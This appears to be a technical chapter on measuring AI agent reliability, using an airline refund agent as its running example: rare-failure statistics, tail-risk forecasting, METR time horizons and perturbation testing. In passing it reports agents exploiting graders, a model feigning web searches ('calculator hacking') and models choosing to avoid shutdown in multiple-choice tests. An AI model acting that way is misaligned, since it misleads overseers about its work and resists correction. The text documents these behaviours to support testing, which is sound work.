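A few thousand runs may be enough for an airline's refunds, but software that flies aircraft needs far more testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

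Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, published this in 1993. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explained why such a demanding requirement is not absurd. At one failure per billion hours, a critical system still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

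Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show that it is no worse than they are.

Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't remove the need for long testing. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system whose developers did this. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next one was 289 units of running time, and the testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the estimate had risen to 1,054 units, but the testing had taken 70 times that long. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error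 only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that one part of the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software, while another part recognises that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

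### Prior evidence and faster tests

Testers usually know something about an agent before they test it, and they can use Bayesian statistics to combine that knowledge with the test results. They start from a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates before the test. If every failure rate is equally likely at the start, then after *n* clean runs the chance that the next *n* will also be clean is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), just over one half. An airline whose previous agent handled 20,000 requests without a serious mistake might reasonably start from a more optimistic prior.

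But if the airline has since replaced the model, most of its confidence comes from the belief that the new model behaves like the old one, which the test has done little to check. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers can demonstrate higher reliability by combining different kinds of evidence, but still not ultra-high reliability.

Some systems can be tested much faster than they run in real use. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and testers can try one every tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would reach the one-in-a-billion level. They didn't think this would help with aircraft, whose control software handles ten or more inputs a second and can't run any faster. They also warned that checking whether each answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

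A refund agent is easier to test this way than an aircraft, because its requests are separate and testers can run thousands of simulated conversations at the same time. Completing 29,956 runs is therefore mainly a question of cost. Checking is still the bottleneck where code can't do it, since a person spending five minutes on each trajectory would need about 2,500 hours to read them all. The airline would also need nearly 30,000 different realistic requests, because repeating a request adds so little evidence.

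### Making rare failures happen more often

Testers can also make failures more common on purpose and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used it to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They made an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations, sampled answers from that version, and weighted each one:

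estimated probability = average of *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

Here *h*(*x*) is 1 if answer *x* is harmful and 0 if it isn't, *p*(*x*) is the original model's probability of writing that answer, and *q*(*x*) is the unsafe version's. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when sampled once for each, but to 74% at least once when sampled 10,000 times for each. Importance sampling matched the estimates from this brute-force sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

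The method requires access to the model's internals, which an airline that rents its model from another company won't have. Each estimate also applies to only one wording of a request, and ordinary rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. If the altered model fails in different ways from the original, a modest sample may miss the original's failures and give an estimate that is too low.

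*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers and approaches a rare event in stages. It might take the tenth of a set of prompts that produce the worst answers, generate similar prompts whose answers are at least as bad, take the worst tenth of those, and so on. Three such stages reach behaviour with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. The paper uses as few as 200 prompts to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write excessively long answers.

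This works only if testers can score how bad each answer is, because they have to pick out the worst tenth. Eshra and colleagues also generated their prompts from a mathematical distribution over tokens and don't present the results as rates for real users. An airline could use such figures to compare two models, but not to predict how many customers will have a problem.

### Forecasting from near misses

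Deliberately producing severe failures can be dangerous even in a test, so it may be safer to measure how close a model comes to failing and extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with a one in 100,000 chance may never cause a failure during the test, but testers can still see that it is riskier than one with a one in a billion chance.

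They first estimate this probability, *p*, for every test prompt, either by sampling many answers or by reading the model's own probabilities for a particular harmful text. They convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the very small values. Then they take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts a straight line for many common distributions. The line gives the score that one prompt in a hundred thousand should exceed, even if the test had only a thousand prompts.

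Risk can grow quickly as the number of prompts increases. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in 100,000, and one prompt in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 1,000. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −11.5 and −6.9, so the second is 60% the size of the first. If the logarithm shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts increases tenfold, the worst prompt in 10,000 has a probability of about 1.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 8%. A test of 1,000 prompts, with one answer to each, would very probably have shown no failures.

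Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and checked the forecasts against results from up to 90,000 others. Across all settings, the forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, it was that close 86% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores.

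A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it can be enough to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a thousand. The method also worked fairly well for misaligned choices, such as avoiding shutdown, although only on multiple-choice questions. The deployments in the study were at most a thousand times the size of the test, while real ones can be millions of times larger. Jones and colleagues also drew the test prompts and the deployment prompts from the same source, whereas an airline can't draw its test prompts from next year's customers.

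### What followed

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on chatbot users' prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. They measured the chance that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example it was too low by a factor of about 60.

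The forecast error has three causes. The highest scores in a small test are partly luck, which on average makes the forecast slightly too high. The true scores may also follow a curve instead of a straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third cause, and the most serious for safety, is that the test may not include a rare kind of input. If one airline customer in 5,000 asks for a refund on behalf of a passenger who has died, and the test contains no such request, the scores on ordinary refunds may not show how the agent will handle it.

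Schwarzer and Niekum addressed this by training the model so that its worst failures fall on the line. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to protect a password, and by a factor of 14 for a small agent that had to cross a grid without stepping into traps. In both cases the worst failures also became less severe. The language models had at most 8 billion parameters. The training also used many examples of the rare inputs, so it is unlikely to help with kinds of requests nobody has thought of.

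OpenAI has taken a more direct approach, using an unreleased model to replay real conversations and counting what goes wrong. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used this method to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, and compared the predictions with ChatGPT conversations after release. Across this release and two earlier ones, most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by at least half between models, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time.

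For GPT-5.4, however, the predictions were no better overall than assuming nothing would change from the previous model. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the real service, which better engineering could reduce. OpenAI announced in June, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), that it had started using the method before releases.

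Because this approach counts failures, the rule of three still applies. A million replayed conversations without a certain failure show that its rate is below about three in a million. A catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear among them. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling, as importance sampling does. Even that would miss failures that arise only when a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't, since the old conversations may never call for those new abilities.

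## Why reliability falls as tasks get longer

A refund takes the airline's agent about six steps. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the refund, it completes about 94% of refunds. At the same rate, a job of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time. If each step succeeds with probability *s*, the chance of completing all *n* steps is *s*^*n*.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
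|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Differences between agents are easier to detect on long tasks than on short ones. By the usual power calculation, distinguishing the agents in the last two rows takes about a thousand runs of each on ten-step tasks, but only about ten on 1,000-step tasks.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake. An agent that notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten has, in effect, a tenth of the error rate. That moves it down one row of the table and raises its success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 90%. But some mistakes are easier to repair than others. If the refund agent looks up the wrong reservation, it can look again, but if it cancels the wrong ticket, the seat may be gone. Mistakes are also harder to notice when a tool doesn't return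 an error message, as with a cancellation tool that accepts any ticket.

The formula also treats errors as independent. In practice they cluster, because some tasks are much harder for an agent than others. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its tasks and 98.1% on the other half. The average is still 99%, but over 100 steps it completes 53% of the tasks instead of the 37% the formula predicts, since more of its errors fall in runs that had already failed.

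Finally, a step may be harder simply because it belongs to a longer task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models an artificial task in which code could check every step, and set each problem at two lengths. In all four experiments, the models did worse on the same opening steps when the task had twice as many steps. The largest single cause seemed to be the longer lists in the longer version's prompt, although for one of the models these added only 144 tokens.

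Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on four kinds of task at five lengths and found that success fell roughly as the formula predicts. Reliability per step rose with model size but levelled off below 100%, even for the strongest. Limiting how much text the models could see made success fall faster, so Mittal concluded that the number of steps causes the decline, not the amount of text. But limiting the text may also have removed information the agents needed, so the result doesn't rule out the effect that Zhao found.

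### Measuring length in human time

Few real tasks divide into equal steps, so testers need another measure of length. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses the time a skilled person would take. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate.

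METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

METR then pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent then makes six independent attempts at each task. Code scores these attempts, and reviewers look for runs that passed by exploiting the grader.

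Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and about a tenth if β is 0.6.

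Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take that estimate literally because the task set contains few very long tasks and many of their human completion times are guesses.

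### How far to trust the horizons

In March, METR (2026) examined how much its own choices affect the results. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. The human times are also rough, since one person can easily take three times as long as is typical for a task, or a third as long. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizon by another 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the size of this effect.

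In one of these checks, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon unexpectedly fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve gives a strong agent almost no chance of failing a very easy task, so even a few such failures flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses 80% at too short a task length and 50% at too long a one. Removing the failures made the curve steeper, which moved the two crossings closer together.

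Outside researchers have found further problems. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) counted people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, and the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The trend is more robust than any single horizon, because the doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

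Multiplying a task's length by a given factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

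Stronger models have since reached the limits of the tasks. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added far longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Progress continued on work that software can check, but models lagged on work that needs judgement. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

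A 12-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can be left alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR compares them with people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, rather than employees who know it well. At a 50% horizon, success rates still vary among tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved about a third, and solved the rest some of the time.

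Repeating a short task many times does not make it a long task. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Similarly, an agent that handles 300 unrelated refunds overnight is doing a short task 300 times, and a mistake with one customer doesn't affect the others. But rebooking 300 passengers from a cancelled flight onto a limited number of seats is a long task, because each booking changes which seats are left for the next passenger.

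The kind of work can matter as much as its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well agents do the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models.

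Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons in real work are far shorter than benchmarks suggest. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work, which puts that estimate at about 12 minutes. The 26.7 hours comes from a general index of capability, not from METR's tests, so the extrapolation may account for some of the gap.

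### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simpler explanation for METR's results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has already got. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, calls this a constant hazard rate. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a sample, with the 50% horizon *h* as the half-life:

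chance of success = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also fixes the ratio between horizons. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), and the 99% horizon is about one sixty-ninth of it (ln 0.99 / ln 0.5). If horizons double every seven months, as METR's original data showed, agents would complete tasks of a given length with 99% reliability almost four years after they do so with 50% reliability. With a doubling time of four months, the gap would be about two years.

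Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as the logistic one, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, that failing any one subtask can fail the whole task, and that agents were not good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly. They completed about half of the 90-minute tasks, so a constant hazard would predict 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

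Most measured ratios have been lower than the model predicts. The original METR study found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The table's 80% figure for GPT-5 comes from METR's report on that model, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-hazard model | – | – | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
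| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 70 minutes | 0.10 |

Part of the decline in the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon comes from the curve METR fits. Excluding failures on very short tasks raises the ratio for Opus 4.6 to at least 0.22. With METR's correction for noisy human times, four different curves put it between 0.17 and 0.20. These estimates are still well below the 0.32 given by Ord's rule, so an airline that used the rule to estimate its agent's 80% horizon from its 50% horizon would overestimate how long a task the agent can complete 80% of the time.

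At 99% reliability, the choice of curve matters even more. Ord's model gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while METR's curve, extended that far, gives about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Does the risk change during a task?

Other researchers soon fitted METR's data with the more flexible Weibull curve, in which the probability of success is exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ). The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Zhao recounts that Gus Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. In 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that agents' hazard rates probably decline during a task.

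Zhao shows that that conclusion doesn't follow from the curve, a difficulty Ord had raised himself in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of its tasks and 8 hours on the other half. It will complete 58% of one-hour tasks, 45% of two-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. If it had a single constant hazard and the same 58% success rate at one hour, it would complete 34% of two-hour tasks and 1% of eight-hour tasks. The agent seems to become steadier as it goes on, even though its hazard is constant during every task, because nearly all of its successes at eight hours come from the easier kind.

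Repeated runs can help distinguish the two explanations. If an agent's hazard is constant, four successes in a row on a one-hour task should be as likely as one success on a four-hour task of the same kind. In METR's data, requiring four successes lowered the success rate about as much as making the task only 2.3 or 2.4 times as long. Making a task four times as long therefore lowered it more than requiring four successes did, which suggests that the hazard rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's later view.

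Even this holds only if the first hour of a four-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task. Testers can't check that assumption using only results recorded at the end of a task, and it failed in all four of Zhao's experiments. Those experiments used an artificial task and two models, so they don't show how large the effect is in METR's tasks. To measure that, a tester would have to check the agent at the same point in a short and a long version of one task.

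### Ten models on short and long tasks

METR's method measures how often agents succeed at each task length but provides little information about how they fail. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, built a set of 396 tasks to study this. The tasks are split equally among software engineering, web research and document processing, and within each field among four lengths, from under five minutes of human time to over two hours. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models three times on every task with each of two scaffolds, and completed 23,392 runs.

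They used four measures. The reliability decay curve plots pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, against task length. The graceful degradation score gives partial credit by adding up the weights of the subtasks an agent completed. The variance amplification factor compares the spread of success rates among long tasks with the spread among short ones. The meltdown onset point is the step at which an agent's tool calls become disorganised.

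Average success in single runs fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest. Partial-credit scores show that the drop varied by field.

| Field | Under 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many steps an agent needs. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, because the person spends most of that time reading. A software task that takes a person just as long needs 15 to 25 calls. An airline should therefore measure its agent's tasks in steps as well as staff hours.

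The four most successful models had the highest variance amplification, between 2.4 and 2.6, while the weakest had 0.26. Khanal and colleagues explain that a weak model's results vary little on long tasks because it fails almost all of them, while a capable model solves some and fails others. This is consistent with the variance of pass-or-fail results, which is roughly *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. MiniMax M2.5's success rate fell from 94% on the two shorter groups to 83% on the two longer ones, which alone would multiply the variance by 2.4, compared with the measured factor of 2.6.

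The measure therefore adds little to the success rates. Khanal and colleagues advise choosing models that score high on it, but an agent that succeeded 99% of the time at every task length would score only 1. The measure also compares different tasks, so it doesn't show whether an agent is consistent when it repeats the same task.

The best models also had the most meltdowns. On the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 had them in 19% of runs and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try more ambitious plans, which sometimes spiral out of control. But their detector is crude. It measures the entropy, or variety, of the tools used in a moving window of five calls, and an agent can cross the threshold only by using at least four different tools in that window. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, searches the web and writes its answer could trigger it while working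 normally, but one that repeats the same useless call would not. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on about 80% of the longest tasks, so the 19% is better read as a warning sign than as a count of breakdowns.

The second scaffold gave the agents a tool for saving notes in a notebook and showed the model the whole notebook at every turn. On the two longer groups of tasks, this lowered the partial-credit scores of four models by 0.06 to 0.14 and changed the other six by 0.03 or less. No model improved. Khanal and colleagues think that writing notes used up steps and the growing notebook took up space, both of which were limited. The result is evidence against this simple notebook, but a scaffold that kept only the notes for the current subtask might do better.

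### What short tests say about long work

A short test can rule an agent out for long tasks, but a good score on one is much less informative. All ten models did worse on the longest tasks than on the shortest, and the two weakest on short tasks completed only 8% of the longest. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B scored 76% and 75% on the shortest tasks but 34% and 55% on the longest. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest score on the shortest tasks and came fourth on the longest.

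Testers can't reliably calculate an agent's success rate on long tasks from its rate on short ones. Khanal and colleagues count a task of 30 to 120 minutes as four times as long as one of under five, so the compounding formula predicts a success rate equal to the short-task rate to the fourth power. Eight of the ten models beat that prediction, including Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, which scored 63% against a predicted 30%. The other two fell below it, including Qwen3 30B, which scored 22% against a predicted 33%. Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than the formula predicts because an agent that makes one mistake tends to persist in it, but the formula already assumes that one mistake makes the whole task fail.

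Khanal and colleagues also recommend splitting long jobs into short ones and restarting the agent for each. This doesn't help much by itself. DeepSeek V3 completed 93% of the shortest tasks, so it would complete four in a row about 74% of the time, below the 80% it scored on the longest tasks. Splitting helps if a person or program checks each piece before the next begins. If a failed piece gets a second, independent try, the chance of completing all four rises to 98%. Real agents tend to fail the same tasks again, so the gain would be smaller.

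Short tests are therefore most useful when someone will check the work at equally short intervals. If an airline's staff approve each rebooking an agent makes, the airline can learn a lot from testing the agent on single rebookings. If the agent will rebook all the passengers on a flight overnight with nobody watching, the airline has to test it on whole flights.

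## Testing under varied conditions

Real customers will not all phrase a request the way the test script does, and the airline's database will not always respond. To find out how much this matters, testers change something about a task and run it again. A change that leaves the right answer the same is called a perturbation. An agent should still refund the sick customer with the insured economy ticket if she types in lower case, if the database writes its dates differently, or if the lookup tool fails once before it works.

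### Rewording the request

When testers reword a request, they change the language but keep the customer's facts and wishes. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five new versions of each task. They defined four strengths of rewording. The mildest swaps synonyms, and the strongest, which they use for their main results, imitates how people type, with typos, abbreviations and half-finished sentences. The score is the success rate on the reworded tasks divided by the success rate on the originals, capped at 1. An agent that completes 80% of the original tasks and 72% of the reworded ones scores 0.9.

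It is hard to reword a task without changing its meaning. In the booking script described earlier, the woman flying from New York to Seattle has three checked bags. One of the published rewordings says she will have "a few bags", three in total, but leaves out that she wants to check them. If an agent then records the wrong number of checked bags, the error doesn't show that it is fragile, because it never got the information. Another task asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewording asks about Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant. The automatic filter removed only leftover formatting and versions shorter than ten characters. An airline that tests this way should have someone read the rewordings before using them.

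Dividing one average success rate by another can also hide many changes in the outcomes of individual tasks. Suppose an agent completes tasks 1 to 40 of 50 in their original wording, and tasks 11 to 50 after a model rewords them. Its success rate is 80% in both cases, so the ratio is a perfect 1, although the rewording changed the outcome of 20 tasks.

### Changing data formats and tool names

Here the customer's words stay the same and the airline's software changes. In one of Rabanser and colleagues' examples, a tool that used to return "flight_number" now returns "flightNumber", a departure time of 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM, and "confirmed" becomes "CONFIRMED". The tool also wraps its whole answer in an extra layer of structure. The names of the tools' inputs change too, so the agent has to use "reservationId" instead of "reservation_id". The test software translates these names back before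 it runs the tool, so the database works as before and the expected end state stays the same. The score is again the success rate after the change divided by the ordinary success rate.

Airlines often update their software, so this test is realistic, but a format change can also alter the data's meaning. The strongest setting, which the main results don't use, shortens "basic economy" to "Y". Real airlines commonly use that letter for full-fare economy, so an agent that knows the industry could misread the fare.

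### Making tools fail

In fault injection, testers make some of the agent's tool calls fail by putting a layer of software between the agent and its tools. Rabanser and colleagues gave each call a 20% chance of a fault. Of these faults, 30% are timeouts, 25% are server errors, 20% are refusals for too many requests, 15% are network failures, and 10% are incomplete, garbled or empty answers.

The right outcome depends on whether the fault is temporary. If the lookup tool times out once, the agent should try again and the customer should still get her refund. If the payment system stays down, the agent should say so and hand the case to a person. The grader needs a second expected outcome for lasting faults like this. The score again compares success with and without the faults.

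Faults that produce an error message are easy to notice. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) also lists stale data and incomplete responses, which can look like normal answers. If a reservation comes back without its insurance field, the refund agent should check again before concluding that the customer has no insurance.

A fault that occurs after an action has succeeded can be worse. If a refund goes through but the confirmation gets lost, an agent that repeats the call may pay the customer twice unless it first checks the payment record. In both Rabanser and colleagues' pseudocode and Gupta's, an injected timeout prevents the tool from running, so repeating the call is always safe. An airline should also test faults that occur after the tool has run.

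The 20% fault rate is also much gentler than it sounds. In Rabanser and colleagues' pseudocode, the layer that injects the fault then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

Errors reach the agent in about 2% of calls. In a refund that takes six calls, the agent would see at least one error in about 12% of runs. If every fault reached the agent, it would see at least one in 74% of runs.

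The scaffold does some of the fault handling, and testers can check that part separately. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) replace the model with a mock, a stand-in that returns prewritten responses, and have code check the recorded trajectory. An airline could script a mock that requests a reservation lookup, make the lookup time out, and confirm that the scaffold tries again. The test would give the same result every time, but it wouldn't test how the real model reacts to an error.

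### Simulating different customers

Two customers with identical bookings can behave very differently. One gives her reservation number in the first message, while another spends three messages describing her illness and has to be asked for the number twice. Testers reproduce this by changing the simulated customer's manner but keeping the same facts and goal. In the Princeton study, the simulated customer gets instructions to keep up the reworded style for the whole conversation, for example by using contractions and filler words.

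The expected end state doesn't change, and this applies to refusals too. A customer who pleads or threatens to complain is no more entitled to a refund than a calm one. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o read the trajectories for cases in which the agent gave in to this kind of pressure. (Customers who lie to get a refund are a matter for tests against deliberate attacks.)

An airline testing an AI agent should score it separately for each type of customer. If the agent succeeds with 95% of fluent English speakers but only 60% of the one in ten customers who struggle with the language, its average is still 91.5%. A simulated customer may also depart from its script. If it says it has no insurance when the script says it does, the agent is right to refuse a request that requires insurance, but the grader will mark the refusal as an error.

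### Comparing related runs

All of these tests use an idea that software engineers call metamorphic testing. The tester runs the system on two related inputs and checks that the results relate as expected, instead of checking one result against an answer key. Engineers have tested self-driving cars this way by blurring or brightening the camera image.

Gupta adapts the method to agents by comparing how they changed the database, since two good conversations can use different words. In most of Gupta's relations, the database should end in the same state, for example when the customer states her wishes in another order, adds irrelevant details or says "tomorrow" instead of giving the date.

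Other relations require the answer to change in a specific way. If the customer no longer has insurance, the agent should refuse the refund. If she booked 23 hours ago instead of nine days ago, she should get the refund whatever her reason. If the booking has two passengers instead of one, each at the same fare, the refund should double. These relations are useful because an agent that approves everything would pass every test in which the answer stays the same.

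The score is the share of pairs that break the relation, but some pairs will differ by chance. If an agent has an 80% chance of handling a case correctly, exactly one of two identical runs will succeed 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Testers therefore also need pairs of identical runs, and should count only disagreement above the rate in those pairs as an effect of the change.

Metamorphic testing can work when nobody knows the right answer. The airline could take yesterday's real requests, run each in two wordings on a copy of the database, and look at the cases where the decisions differ. This test would still miss an agent that never accepts bad weather as a reason, because that agent would wrongly refuse both wordings.

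### Covering the combinations

Coverage is the share of an agent's possible situations that its tests include. Changing one condition at a time leaves out combinations, and the number of combinations grows quickly as conditions are added. Suppose the airline varies eight conditions: the fare, the time since booking, the reason for cancelling, the payment method, the wording, the customer's manner, the date format and the state of the lookup tool. With three settings for each, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations.

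A common compromise is pairwise coverage, in which every pair of settings from two different conditions appears in at least one test. A list of tests that achieves this is called a covering array. The nine tests below cover every such pair for four conditions with three settings each, which have 81 possible combinations.

| Wording | Customer | Date format | Lookup tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Calm | 2026-05-20 | Works |
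| Formal | Upset | 20 May 2026 | Slow |
| Formal | Hurried | 05/20/2026 | Fails once |
| Casual | Calm | 20 May 2026 | Fails once |
| Casual | Upset | 05/20/2026 | Works |
| Casual | Hurried | 2026-05-20 | Slow |
| With typos | Calm | 05/20/2026 | Slow |
| With typos | Upset | 2026-05-20 | Fails once |
| With typos | Hurried | 20 May 2026 | Works |

Thirteen tests are enough to cover all 252 pairs of settings across the eight conditions. Each test covers 28 pairs. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) lists 13 as the smallest possible number. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes ready-made arrays for many other cases.

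Pairwise coverage can miss failures that need three or more conditions at once. In the table, no test combines casual wording, an upset customer and a failing lookup tool, so an agent that fails only under that combination would pass all nine tests. The 13 tests for eight conditions cover at most 728 of the 1,512 possible triples.

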